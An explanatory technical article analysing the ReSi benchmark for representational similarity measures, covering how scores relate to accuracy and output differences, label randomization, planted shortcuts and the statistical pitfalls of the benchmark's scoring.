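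GULP differs from older measures in its regularization parameter, λ. ReSi sets λ to 0, so it in effect tests a form of CCA, and a poor score is not evidence against GULP with regularization.

The fixed neighbourhood size also covers a different share of the inputs on each dataset. Ten neighbours are 1% of the 1,000 inputs that ReSi uses from Cora but 0.1% of the 10,000 from Flickr, so Jaccard similarity is a much more local measure on Flickr. RTD's samples of 500 contain 50% of the Cora inputs but only 5% of the Flickr inputs. Sampling keeps RTD's running time manageable on larger datasets, where the running times of the 24 measures differ by orders of magnitude, but the nearest points in a sample are usually further apart than the nearest points in the full data.

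## Do similarity scores track differences in accuracy and output?

For the first two ReSi tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of architecture and dataset. In Test 1, they compared the models' similarity scores with gaps in accuracy, and in Test 2, with differences in individual predictions.

### Three ways to measure a difference in behaviour

A classifier with C classes returns C probabilities for each input and predicts the class with the highest one. For N inputs, the probabilities form an output matrix O, whose row Oᵢ belongs to input i. If q(O) is the share of correct predictions, the difference in accuracy between two models is

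Δacc = |q(O) − q(O′)|.

The formula for output disagreement is

ΔDis = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmax Oᵢ ≠ argmax O′ᵢ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the two top classes differ and 0 if they match. The third quantity uses all the probabilities:

ΔJSD = (1/2N) Σᵢ JSD(Oᵢ ‖ O′ᵢ).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two, M = (Oᵢ + O′ᵢ)/2:

JSD(Oᵢ ‖ O′ᵢ) = ½ Σ_c Oᵢ_c log₂(Oᵢ_c / M_c) + ½ Σ_c O′ᵢ_c log₂(O′ᵢ_c / M_c).

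The Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for models that put all their probability on different classes. The extra factor of ½ in ReSi's formula does not affect the order of pairs, so it does not change a Spearman correlation.

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on most inputs. In this invented example, three models classify five photographs:

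| Photograph | True class | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | fox | dog |
| 3 | fox | fox | fox | fox |
| 4 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| 5 | dog | fox | dog | dog |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 80% |

| Pair | Accuracy gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 points | 80% |
| A–C | 20 points | 20% |
| B–C | 20 points | 60% |

No measure could get full marks in both tests, because it would have to score A and B as the most similar pair in Test 1 and as the least similar pair in Test 2.

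The accuracy gap between two models and the rate at which they disagree constrain each other. The gap can't be larger than the disagreement rate, because models that give the same answer are both right or both wrong. The disagreement rate can't be larger than the sum of their error rates, because at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time have no accuracy gap, but they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of inputs.

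Disagreement and JSD can also give different results. Suppose one model gives a film review a 51% chance of being positive and another gives it 49%. The models disagree, but the JSD is only 0.0003. If the probabilities are 99% and 55%, the models agree, but the JSD is 0.24. Disagreement depends heavily on borderline inputs, where a tiny change in probability can change the answer.

### Why only the seed varies

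Klabunde and colleagues restricted these tests to models that differ only in seed, to exclude other possible causes as far as they could. If they had compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, both the accuracy and the representation would differ, but the two differences might be unrelated. A measure could then score well just by detecting the architecture. Fixing the architecture, dataset and training recipe prevents this.

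The drawback is that the models may differ very little in the behaviour the measures should track. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* instead tests how well measures distinguish models that behave differently.

Changing the seed also affects some architectures more than others. The graph networks, ResNets and VGGs started from random weights. The vision transformers started from weights already trained on a larger set of images, and ALBERT and SmolLM2 started from weights already trained on text. Any two ALBERT models were identical until the second stage of training, called fine-tuning. Klabunde and colleagues expected the fine-tuning seed to make little difference for BERT, so they started from separately pretrained copies, which also differ in their pretraining seed.

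### Accuracy gaps

CKA's scores on the vision models show how much the results vary:

| Architecture | ImageNet100, accuracy | ImageNet100, JSD | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| ResNet34 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| ResNet101 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| VGG11 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| VGG19 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
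| ViT-B/32 | −0.26 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.81 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

On ImageNet100, CKA scores 0.36 for ResNet18 and −0.20 for VGG19. On CIFAR-100 the signs are reversed, so the difference between the two architectures does not hold across datasets.

Other measures are no more consistent. On ImageNet100, six measures each have the top accuracy score for at least one of the seven architectures. On graphs, second-order cosine similarity scores 0.54 for GCN on Flickr and −0.47 for the same architecture on OGBN-Arxiv. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, only two of the 24 measures score above zero, and Jaccard similarity scores −0.46. Taken at face value, the Jaccard score would mean that the further apart two of these models are in accuracy, the more neighbours their representations share. There is no obvious reason for this, and chance is a more likely explanation.

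In the language domain, CKA scores −0.06 for BERT on SST2 and 0.66 for ALBERT. The difference in starting points could explain at most part of this gap. Separately pretrained BERT models may differ in many ways that are irrelevant to film reviews, and these differences could hide the ones that affect accuracy. But the starting points differ in the same way on MNLI, where CKA scores 0.18 for BERT and 0.17 for ALBERT.

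Most of the accuracy scores on ImageNet100 appear to be noise. If no measure were related to accuracy, about eight of the table's 164 valid scores would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and half of those would have the wrong sign. Twelve are significant, and four of those have the wrong sign.

Similarity measures have little to detect when two models differ only slightly in accuracy. If the models differ by 0.4 percentage points on the 5,000 test images of ImageNet100, one gets a net 20 more images right. CKA compares the models on all 12.5 million pairs of images, so those 20 images can hardly affect its value. Such a small gap also doesn't reliably show which model is better. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the images, the gap has a standard error of √(0.2/5000), or about 0.6 points, so a new sample of images could easily reverse their order.

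### Differences in individual predictions

Klabunde and colleagues expected Test 2 to be more robust because individual predictions contain more detail than one accuracy figure, and the results support this. On ImageNet100, 25 of the 164 JSD correlations are significant with the right sign, compared with eight for accuracy, although another ten JSD correlations are significant with the wrong sign.

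The next table shows ReSi's published correlations for five well-known measures, averaged over ten settings for graphs, six for language and thirteen for vision. The language results use the token that the classifier reads. The vision averages leave out ViT-L/32 on CIFAR-100, an outlier that would distort them.

| Measure | Graphs, accuracy | Graphs, JSD | Language, accuracy | Language, JSD | Vision, accuracy | Vision, JSD |
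|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Distance correlation | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Jaccard similarity | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| RSA | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

All five measures track JSD better than accuracy in all three domains. The correlations are still modest, and only one average exceeds 0.4.

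For readers who regard output difference as the best standard, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision, distance correlation for language and RSA for graphs. The case for each is different:

- **Vision.** Jaccard similarity has a clear lead over the other four measures, which comes mostly from ImageNet100. Its average JSD correlation there is 0.21, compared with 0.08 for Orthogonal Procrustes and 0.07 for CKA. On CIFAR-100 the three are close together.
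- **Language.** Distance correlation has a positive JSD correlation in all six settings. Aligned cosine similarity has a higher average, 0.46, but its correlation with output disagreement is slightly negative for BERT and ALBERT on MNLI.
- **Graphs.** RSA and Jaccard similarity are level on JSD. RSA is ahead on output disagreement, with an average of 0.25 against 0.20.

None of these leads is large compared with the variation between settings. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that Jaccard similarity has the best average rank of all measures for JSD in ReSi, but its rank in individual settings ranges from 1 to 18. On ImageNet100, it scores 0.47 for ViT-B/32 and −0.30 for ViT-L/32. A researcher who picks it for a new vision model is making the best choice on average, but can't be confident that it will work well for that model.

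In the vision domain, output disagreement is usually harder to track than JSD. Over the same thirteen settings, Jaccard similarity's average is 0.34 for JSD and 0.23 for disagreement, and CKA's is 0.24 for JSD and 0.11 for disagreement. This is probably partly because a small shift in a representation slightly changes the probabilities, but changes the predicted class only if the input was already close to a boundary.

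### How much evidence 45 pairs contain

For most measures, the significance stars in ReSi's tables start at correlations of about 0.29 for the 5% level and 0.38 for the 1% level, the usual thresholds for 45 independent observations. The 45 pairs are not independent because they share ten models, so the stars overstate the strength of the evidence.

Suppose, for example, that each model has one number, uᵢ, for how unusual its representation is and another, vᵢ, for how unusual its behaviour is. Let the representational distance between models i and j be uᵢ + uⱼ and their difference in behaviour be vᵢ + vⱼ. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation over the 45 pairs then exactly equals the correlation between u and v over the ten models. Forming pairs has added no information, so the right threshold for the 5% level is the one for ten observations, about 0.63. Real distances are not exact sums like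 these, so the right threshold in practice probably lies between 0.29 and 0.63. Most of the starred results in Test 1 fall in that range.

One odd model can be enough to produce a significance star. If one of the ten models has an unusual representation and, for unrelated reasons, one has an unusual accuracy, there is a one-in-ten chance that they are the same model. In that case, the nine pairs that include it have both the largest accuracy gaps and the lowest similarity. Even if the other 36 pairs are in random order, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.48, well past the threshold for the 1% level, so a coincidence with a 10% probability would receive two stars.

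The 24 measures are not 24 independent checks, since they all use the same ten representations. If one model's accuracy and representation both differ markedly from the others', many measures will detect the difference and their benchmark scores will rise together. If the most and least accurate models happen to have similar representations, many benchmark scores will fall together. This may have happened with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

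The significance stars have a further problem for linear regression and PWCCA, whose scores depend on which model comes first. Their stars start at a correlation of about 0.21, which fits 90 observations, so ReSi appears to count each pair of models once in each direction, although the second direction adds little new information. For BERT on SST2, the stars in Test 2 start at about 0.15, which would fit 190 pairs from twenty models better than 45 pairs from ten.

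A permutation test called the Mantel test would account for pairs that share a model. The analyst shuffles the ten models' outputs among the ten representations, recomputes all 45 differences and the correlation, and repeats this many times. Shuffling whole models preserves the dependence between pairs. The observed correlation is significant if few of the shuffled correlations are as high. Training more models would help more, since the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of models.

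### The large vision transformer on CIFAR-100

ViT-L/32 on CIFAR-100 is an outlier in Test 1. Of the 23 measures with a valid score, 14 reach at least 0.8, including CKA at 0.90 and RTD and Permutation Procrustes at 0.93. Scores range from −0.31 to 0.15 for the smaller ViT-B/32 on the same dataset, and from −0.33 to 0.35 for ViT-L/32 on ImageNet100, so network size alone can't explain the high scores.

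One hypothesis is that a few of the ten training runs went badly. Their accuracy would be much lower and their representations would look different from the rest, and almost any measure could detect that. To see whether this could produce such high scores, suppose that the good runs are equally good and that each bad run is worse by a clearly different amount. Suppose also that a measure detects how bad the bad runs are but is useless otherwise. It puts the pairs of good runs in random order, and it can't tell one good run from another when comparing them with the same bad run. The expected correlations are:

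| Bad runs out of ten | Expected Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.89 |

Three bad runs would therefore be enough to explain a score of about 0.9, even for a measure that could not rank the seven good runs at all.

Several other results fit this hypothesis. Klabunde and colleagues report that their vision transformers performed worse than the ResNets despite attempts to improve the training settings, and they suspect that they trained the models for too few steps. Permutation Procrustes, which ignores fewer changes than any other measure in ReSi, scores 0.93 for accuracy here but never above 0.27 in the other vision settings. This suggests that the difference here is large enough for even this measure to detect.

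The results of Test 2 point the same way. A failed run has lower accuracy, disagrees more often with the others and gives different probabilities, so ranking pairs of runs by any of these three differences should give a similar order. For ViT-L/32 on CIFAR-100, CKA scores 0.90 for accuracy, 0.80 for disagreement and 0.89 for JSD. For ViT-B/32, the smaller model, it scores −0.17, 0.52 and 0.81. The ViT-B/32 runs evidently differed in their probabilities in ways CKA could detect, but these differences had little to do with accuracy.

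The evidence is indirect, however, because a smooth spread of accuracies across all ten runs could produce equally high scores even if no run had failed. The ReSi paper does not list the ten accuracies, so the hypothesis remains open. The trained models are public, and evaluating these ten on the CIFAR-100 test set would settle it.

Either explanation would affect how to read the rest of Test 1. If accuracy varied much more in this setting than elsewhere, the measures can track accuracy when models differ substantially in it. Their scores near zero in other settings may then be due more to the ten models having similar accuracy than to any fault in the measures. The averages are also sensitive to this one setting. Including it would raise CKA's average accuracy correlation in vision from 0.05 to 0.11.

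### Differences that come from the classifier

In most of these networks, a final linear step turns the representation Rᵢ of an input into probabilities:

Oᵢ = softmax(RᵢW + b),

where the softmax function converts any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Two models with the same R can have different weights W or offsets b. If one has a slightly higher offset for "positive", it will label more borderline film reviews as positive. Every similarity measure should rate the two representations as identical, but the outputs differ, and the test counts that against the measure.

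Frances Ding and colleagues instead trained new classifiers on the representations and used their accuracy. Training every new classifier in the same way removes differences that arose in the original classifiers. The resulting accuracies are a better measure of the information available in each representation, though they still depend on the type of classifier.

The elephant network illustrates the opposite problem, a difference in representation that does not affect the output. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither contains any information about the correct answer that the other lacks. It defines them as representationally similar if the same holds for information about the whole input. Representational similarity implies functional similarity, since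 the correct answer is a function of the input. The converse does not hold, because two networks can discard different details that the task does not require. For example, two networks could both recognize a dog in a photograph even if only one of them keeps the colour of the background.

Under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, functionally similar representations would lead to the same predictions with perfect classifiers, but may lead to different ones with actual classifiers. ReSi uses the outputs of actual classifiers. A low correlation in Test 2 can therefore mean that a measure missed a relevant difference, that it correctly detected an irrelevant one, or that the outputs differed because of the classifiers.

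Using the last hidden layer should reduce the problem of irrelevant differences, since information the network does not need is most likely to have been discarded by that point. But earlier layers may contain signs of a model's accuracy that the last layer lacks, since Khandaita and Gerken obtained higher accuracy correlations for BERT and SmolLM2 on SST2 by combining layers from across the network.

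## Telling apart models trained on true and random labels

In Test 3, Klabunde and colleagues made models differ by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. They trained five models at each level of randomization and required similarity measures to score two models from the same level as more alike than two from different levels.

### What memorizing does to a representation

A network trained on correct labels can learn patterns that the members of a class share. Networks can also fit random labels, which have no such patterns. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks memorized randomly labelled data from several datasets, reaching zero training error but not generalizing to new images.

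Memorizing should especially change the last hidden layer, because that layer is the classifier's input. A network trained on correct labels can group photographs of dogs together there, while one trained on random labels has to represent a dog, a lorry and a pear so that the classifier gives them the same label whenever their assigned labels match. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found that training on random labels makes little progress at first, which they attribute to conflicting weight updates from images with the same label. Once the network maps these unrelated images to similar internal features, it fits the labels quickly.

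The spread of the activations may change too. In neural collapse, an idealized pattern, all training inputs of one class end up at a single point. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), memorizing wrongly labelled examples may loosen these clusters. The survey also describes an exception, "benign memorization", in which networks learn useful features from randomly labelled data if they are trained on randomly altered inputs, such as crops and flips. How far the representation changes therefore depends on how the network is trained.

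### How ReSi randomized the labels

Klabunde and colleagues prepared training data with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels randomized, plus unaltered data. The procedure differed by domain:

| Models | Source of a random label | Levels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graph networks | Any existing class except the correct one | 0%, 25%, 100% |
| BERT and ALBERT | Five new labels unrelated to the data | 0%, 75%, 100% |
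| SmolLM2 | Five new labels unrelated to the data | 0%, 100% |
| Vision networks | Any of the 100 classes, including the correct one | 0%, 50%, 75% |

The label randomization levels were chosen based on the models' accuracy. Graph networks learned hardly any relationship between features and true labels when more than 25% of labels were randomized, so the 50% and 75% groups added little. For SmolLM2, three levels did not separate by accuracy, so two were kept.

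The same percentage of random labels means different things in different domains. In the noisiest vision group, about 26% of a class's images still have the correct label and 0.75% have each wrong label, so the true class remains easy to identify. In the fully random graph group, no node has its correct label.

The accuracy check shows that randomization made the models worse at the real task, but not that they memorized the random labels. ReSi's general settings train SmolLM2 for 500 steps with 16 examples each, or 8,000 examples in total. Both language datasets are many times larger, so the fully random SmolLM2 models probably saw most labels once or never. They may have neither found a pattern nor memorized much.

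### What the scores mean

ReSi's published AUPRCs do not fit a calculation that puts all pairs in one list, for which chance would be 0.29 with three groups. They do fit one that scores each group separately and averages the results. With three groups, each group has 10 pairs of its own and 50 pairs with outsiders, which puts chance at 10/60, or 0.17. With two groups, as for SmolLM2, it is 10/35, or 0.29. (Random scores would average slightly more, about 0.22 and 0.35, because average precision runs high on short lists.)

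An AUPRC of 0.17 or 0.18 in ReSi's tables indicates chance-level performance rather than a reversed ranking. Uniformity difference gives good evidence of this. For both vision transformers on ImageNet100, it has a conformity rate of 0.00 and an AUPRC of 0.17, exactly the results of assigning every pair the same value. Magnitude difference has an AUPRC of 0.18 for GAT on Flickr but is correct on 47% of comparisons, which would be practically impossible with a single list.

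Scoring by group also makes it possible to work out which comparisons a measure failed. Suppose that a group's own 10 pairs either all outscore its 25 pairs with another group or all fall below them. If they outscore the pairs with both other groups, that group's AUPRC is 1. If 25 outsider pairs come first, it is (1/26 + 2/27 + … + 10/35) / 10, or 0.17. If all 50 come first, it is 0.10. The averages for three groups match several of ReSi's results for ResNet18 almost exactly:

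| Other groups outscored, for each of the three groups | Conformity rate | AUPRC | Matching result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | CKA on ImageNet100 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | Orthogonal Procrustes on ImageNet100 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | CKA on CIFAR-100 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Orthogonal Procrustes on CIFAR-100 |

CKA separates the three groups perfectly on ImageNet100 but fails two of the six kinds of comparison on CIFAR-100. Procrustes fails one kind on ImageNet100 and three on CIFAR-100. An AUPRC of 0.42 is well above chance, but here it means that the measure placed one group correctly, one half correctly and one not at all.

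### Why crude measures do well

Measures that discard most of the representation often beat the well-known ones. All of the settings below have three groups, so chance is 0.17:

| Measure | GraphSAGE, Cora | GraphSAGE, Flickr | BERT, SST2 | ALBERT, SST2 | ResNet18, ImageNet100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
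| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| RSM norm difference | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Magnitude difference | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concentricity difference | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| IMD | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Magnitude difference compares only the lengths of two networks' average rows, yet it gets a perfect score for ResNet18 on both datasets. A perfect score requires the lengths to be similar within each group and clearly different between groups. For example, if the lengths were within 0.4 of 3 in one group, 5 in another and 8 in the third, two models from the same group would differ by at most 0.8 and two from different groups by at least 1.2. The result shows that label noise changed the length of the average row consistently. It does not show whether noise made it longer or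 shorter, or whether two models from the same group represent any particular photograph similarly.

The RSM norm difference is also sensitive to size, and it is more reliable. It averages 0.95 over the fourteen vision settings, compared with 0.83 for magnitude difference and 0.72 for Orthogonal Procrustes. Distance correlation uses the same tables of distances but ignores their overall scale. It scores only 0.45 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where the RSM norm difference scores 0.96. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, distance correlation scores 0.43 and the RSM norm difference scores 0.92. In these settings, much of the evidence of label noise seems to lie in the overall scale of the distances between the inputs' representations, which many measures remove before comparing representations.

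For BERT on SST2, magnitude is little help, but concentricity difference scores 0.96. Concentricity is the average cosine similarity between each row and the mean row, so it falls as the rows' directions spread out. A model that has learned to classify film reviews may represent positive and negative ones as vectors pointing in different directions. If the two directions are 120 degrees apart and equally common, every row is 60 degrees from the mean and the concentricity is 0.5. A model whose training did not reward separating the reviews could represent them all in roughly the same direction, with a concentricity near 1. This would explain the result, but we can't tell from the published scores which group had the higher concentricity. Klabunde and colleagues conclude only that concentricity is fairly informative about how much BERT memorized during training.

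Magnitude difference scores only 0.53 for ResNet101 on ImageNet100, and concentricity difference scores only 0.23 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, so neither statistic works in every setting. Testing SmolLM2 on MNLI hardly distinguishes good measures from bad ones, because 22 of the 24 measures score 1.00.

### Are models trained on random labels alike?

The test assumes that two models trained on equally noisy labels are more alike than two trained at different noise levels. This is plausible for correct labels, since the models have the same patterns to learn, but much less clear for random ones.

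Gu and Tresp trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and another four with random labels. In each group, two networks differed only in seed and the other two had other architectures. They generated images that strongly activated each class of one network and compared the probabilities that the other networks assigned to them. The networks trained on correct labels behaved almost identically, whatever their architecture, while those trained on random labels differed widely even when only the seed had changed. They call this "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". Similarity fell gradually as the share of random labels rose.

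Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty networks on the same randomly labelled copy of CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on ordinary test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. The predicted class of a test image was uniformly distributed across networks, so knowing one network's prediction did not help predict another's. ReSi also takes its representations from held-out inputs, where memorizing networks have the least in common.

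Both studies compared outputs, and two networks might produce different outputs from similar representations. But both studies gave every network the same random labels. ReSi's graph networks had less in common, because ReSi drew new random labels for each training seed, so two models in the fully random group learned different targets for the same nodes. Their labels for a given node match only one time in six on Cora, which has seven classes, and one time in 39 on OGBN-Arxiv, which has forty.

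These labels carry a little information because they always exclude the true class. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that memorizing is therefore not the only way to fit them, since features that identify the true class help to rule it out. With seven equally common classes, knowing the true class provides log₂(7/6), or 0.22 bits, of information about the random label, compared with 2.81 bits about a correct one. Anything the random-label models learned this way would also make them more like the models trained on correct labels, making the groups even harder to tell apart.

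### How a correct measure can lose points

A simple model shows what this does to the scores. Suppose that every representation combines a part that all networks share with a part unique to that network, and that a network's correlation with the shared part is a. If the unique parts are unrelated, the similarity between networks i and j is aᵢaⱼ. Let a be 0.9 for correct labels, 0.7 for 25% random labels and 0.3 for fully random ones. The true similarities are then:

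| | 0% random | 25% random | 100% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0% random** | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| **25% random** | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| **100% random** | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Two fully random models have a similarity of 0.09, less than either has with a model trained on correct labels. A measure that returned exactly these values would fail every comparison for the fully random group and half of those for the 25% group. Its conformity rate would be 0.50 and its AUPRC 0.42. This pattern doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because aᵢ² is greater than aᵢaⱼ only when aᵢ is greater than aⱼ. Models in each group are therefore more similar to each other than to models from noisier groups, but more similar still to models from cleaner groups.

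Procrustes and Jaccard similarity show this pattern for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. It also appears for GraphSAGE on Cora, where CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and both correlation matches all have an AUPRC of 0.42 and a conformity rate of 0.51. IMD scores 0.97 there because it does not match up inputs, so it can group networks that have memorized entirely different things.

The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two scores would be the same if similarity rose with noise. Gu and Tresp's results make such a rise less likely, and the raw similarity values for ReSi's public models would show whether it occurred.

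The results on OGBN-Arxiv count against the objection. CKA scores 1.00 there for all three architectures, even though each fully random model had its own labels. Models trained on different random labels can therefore still be more similar to each other than to models in the other groups. One possible reason is that these networks failed to fit so many arbitrary labels and ended up with similarly uninformative representations. The accuracies ReSi reports for this test use correct labels, so they cannot confirm this.

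Klabunde and colleagues concede that "we cannot fully control what models learn", but say the tests would still show whether a measure can recover the training condition from the representations alone. By that standard, magnitude difference's perfect scores for ResNet18 are justified, because it detects label noise. Procrustes, which scored 0.42, may be more accurate for a researcher who wants to know whether two networks represent the same inputs in the same way. A narrower test could avoid the problem by requiring a measure only to rate two models trained on correct labels as more similar than one of them and a model trained on random labels.

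## Telling apart models trained with shortcuts or augmented data

In the label test, models that memorized random labels may have had little in common with one another. Tests 4 and 5 largely avoid this problem because they keep the labels correct and change only the inputs, so the models in each group have shared patterns to learn. Test 4 adds a shortcut, which is a clue that gives away the label. Test 5 uses augmentation, which alters the training data without changing the correct answer. Both are scored like Test 3, with five models per group, but they have opposite weaknesses. Many measures get full marks on shortcuts, while on augmentation some settings give scores hardly better than chance.

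### How ReSi plants a shortcut

A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't part of the task. Image classifiers can learn to rely on backgrounds or watermarks in this way. To control which features the models use, Klabunde and colleagues added artificial ones:

- **Vision.** Each of the 100 classes has its own colour, and every image contains a small coloured dot at a random position.
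- **Language.** BERT and ALBERT read an extra token in front of each text, with one new token for each class. SmolLM2 gets the answer itself in its prompt.
- **Graphs.** Each node has a label code added to its features, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the class.

The groups differ in how often the shortcut is right. At 100% reliability, an image classifier can ignore the object and use the colour of the dot. At 0%, the colours are random and the classifier has to recognize the object. The language datasets need a higher minimum, set at the share of the most common class, because a token that was always wrong would reveal the answer when there are only two classes.

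| Data | Reliability levels trained | Levels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| SST2 | 55.8%, 66.8%, 77.9%, 88.9%, 100% | 55.8%, 88.9%, 100% |
| MNLI | 35.4%, 51.6%, 67.7%, 83.9%, 100% | 35.4%, 83.9%, 100% |
| Vision | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0%, 75%, 100% |

All models then process the same test inputs, which have random shortcuts to help distinguish models that rely on the shortcut from models that don't. If a photograph of a dog has a dot in the colour for pears, a model that recognizes dogs still places it among the dogs, but a model that goes by colour places it among the pears. If the dot had the colour for dogs, both models would place the photograph among the dogs, and their representations might look alike.

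Researchers can also use random shortcuts to check that training worked. The more a model relies on the dot, the more accuracy it loses when the dot becomes uninformative. Klabunde and colleagues kept only the reliability levels at which the resulting accuracies formed reasonably distinct clusters.

The colour code was drawn once and used for every vision model, so two models that rely on the dot tend to make the same mistakes. By contrast, two graph networks trained on fully random labels in Test 3 learned different labels for the same nodes. The assumption that models from the same group are alike is therefore safer for the vision models than for these graph networks.

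### Which measures detect shortcuts

All settings in this test have three groups. Under the group-by-group scoring that fits ReSi's published numbers, random scores would average about 0.22.

| Measure | GraphSAGE, Flickr | GCN, Flickr | BERT, SST2 | ALBERT, SST2 | SmolLM2, MNLI | ResNet18, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
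| Jaccard similarity | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Eigenspace overlap | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| GULP | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| RSM norm difference | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Magnitude difference | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

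For ResNet18 on ImageNet100, twelve of the 24 measures score 1.00 and another five score at least 0.97. Orthogonal Procrustes scores 1.00 for six of the seven architectures on this dataset and 0.99 for the other. The test is too easy on ImageNet100 to show which of the leading measures is best. AUPRC depends only on the order of the pairs, so two measures that both score 1.00 may separate the groups by very different margins.

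The choice of groups contributes to this ceiling. Klabunde and colleagues dropped the vision models trained at 25% and 50% reliability because their accuracies overlapped too much with those of other groups. Those models would probably have been the hardest to assign to the right group, so adding them back might separate the leading measures, but it would also make the correct grouping less certain.

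The test distinguishes the leading measures from the cruder ones that did well on random labels. Averaged over the fourteen vision settings, the RSM norm difference falls from 0.95 on random labels to 0.71 on shortcuts, and magnitude difference falls from 0.83 to 0.52, while Orthogonal Procrustes rises from 0.72 to 0.98. This makes sense if the dot mainly changes which images a model treats as similar. A model that groups photographs by colour may produce a cloud of points with about the same size and spread as one that groups them by object. The three summary statistics and IMD would miss such a change because they do not match up inputs. None of these four scores above 0.87 for any architecture on ImageNet100.

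For GraphSAGE on Flickr, seven of the eight alignment measures score 1.00, as do CKA, distance correlation and RSA, but GULP, eigenspace overlap and PWCCA all score 0.43. These three measures are based on canonical correlations, as is SVCCA, but SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance and scores 0.93. The shortcut may therefore have changed the high-variance directions, while the low-variance ones mostly added noise. But for ResNet18 on ImageNet100, PWCCA scores 0.99 and SVCCA only 0.55, so discarding low-variance directions does not always help.

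For GCN on the same Flickr data, only the three neighbourhood measures score 1.00, and CKA drops to 0.28. GraphSAGE's accuracy also depended much more on shortcuts than that of the other graph networks, which Klabunde and colleagues suggest may be due to how each architecture updates a node's information. GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, while GCN averages them together, which should dilute a code attached to a single node. If the shortcut had only a modest effect on GCN, it could have changed which nodes were closest to each other without much changing their overall arrangement, which is mostly what CKA depends on.

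The effect on accuracy was smallest on Cora, probably because the models could easily fit the training labels without help. The measures also score lower there. For P-GNN, which ReSi runs only on Cora, the best measure scores 0.43.

### Shortcuts in language models

For BERT on SST2, all three neighbourhood measures reach the best score, 0.64, followed by Permutation Procrustes at 0.55. A score of 0.64 is better than it may sound, because Jaccard similarity earns it by getting 87% of the required comparisons right.

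One reason for the difficulty may be that two of the groups had very similar training data. The token matches the correct label in 88.9% of reviews in one group and 100% in the other. The BERT models were also pretrained separately, which adds differences unrelated to shortcuts. Most measures score higher on SST2 for the ALBERT models, which share a starting point. On MNLI, however, Orthogonal Procrustes scores 0.60 for BERT and 0.48 for ALBERT, so the starting point cannot fully explain the results.

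These scores use only the token that the classifier reads. When Klabunde and colleagues instead averaged the representations of all tokens in a review, the score for Jaccard similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.54 for BERT on SST2, and the score for CKA fell from 0.38 to 0.27. Averaging may dilute the effect of the shortcut, because the other tokens affect the answer less directly.

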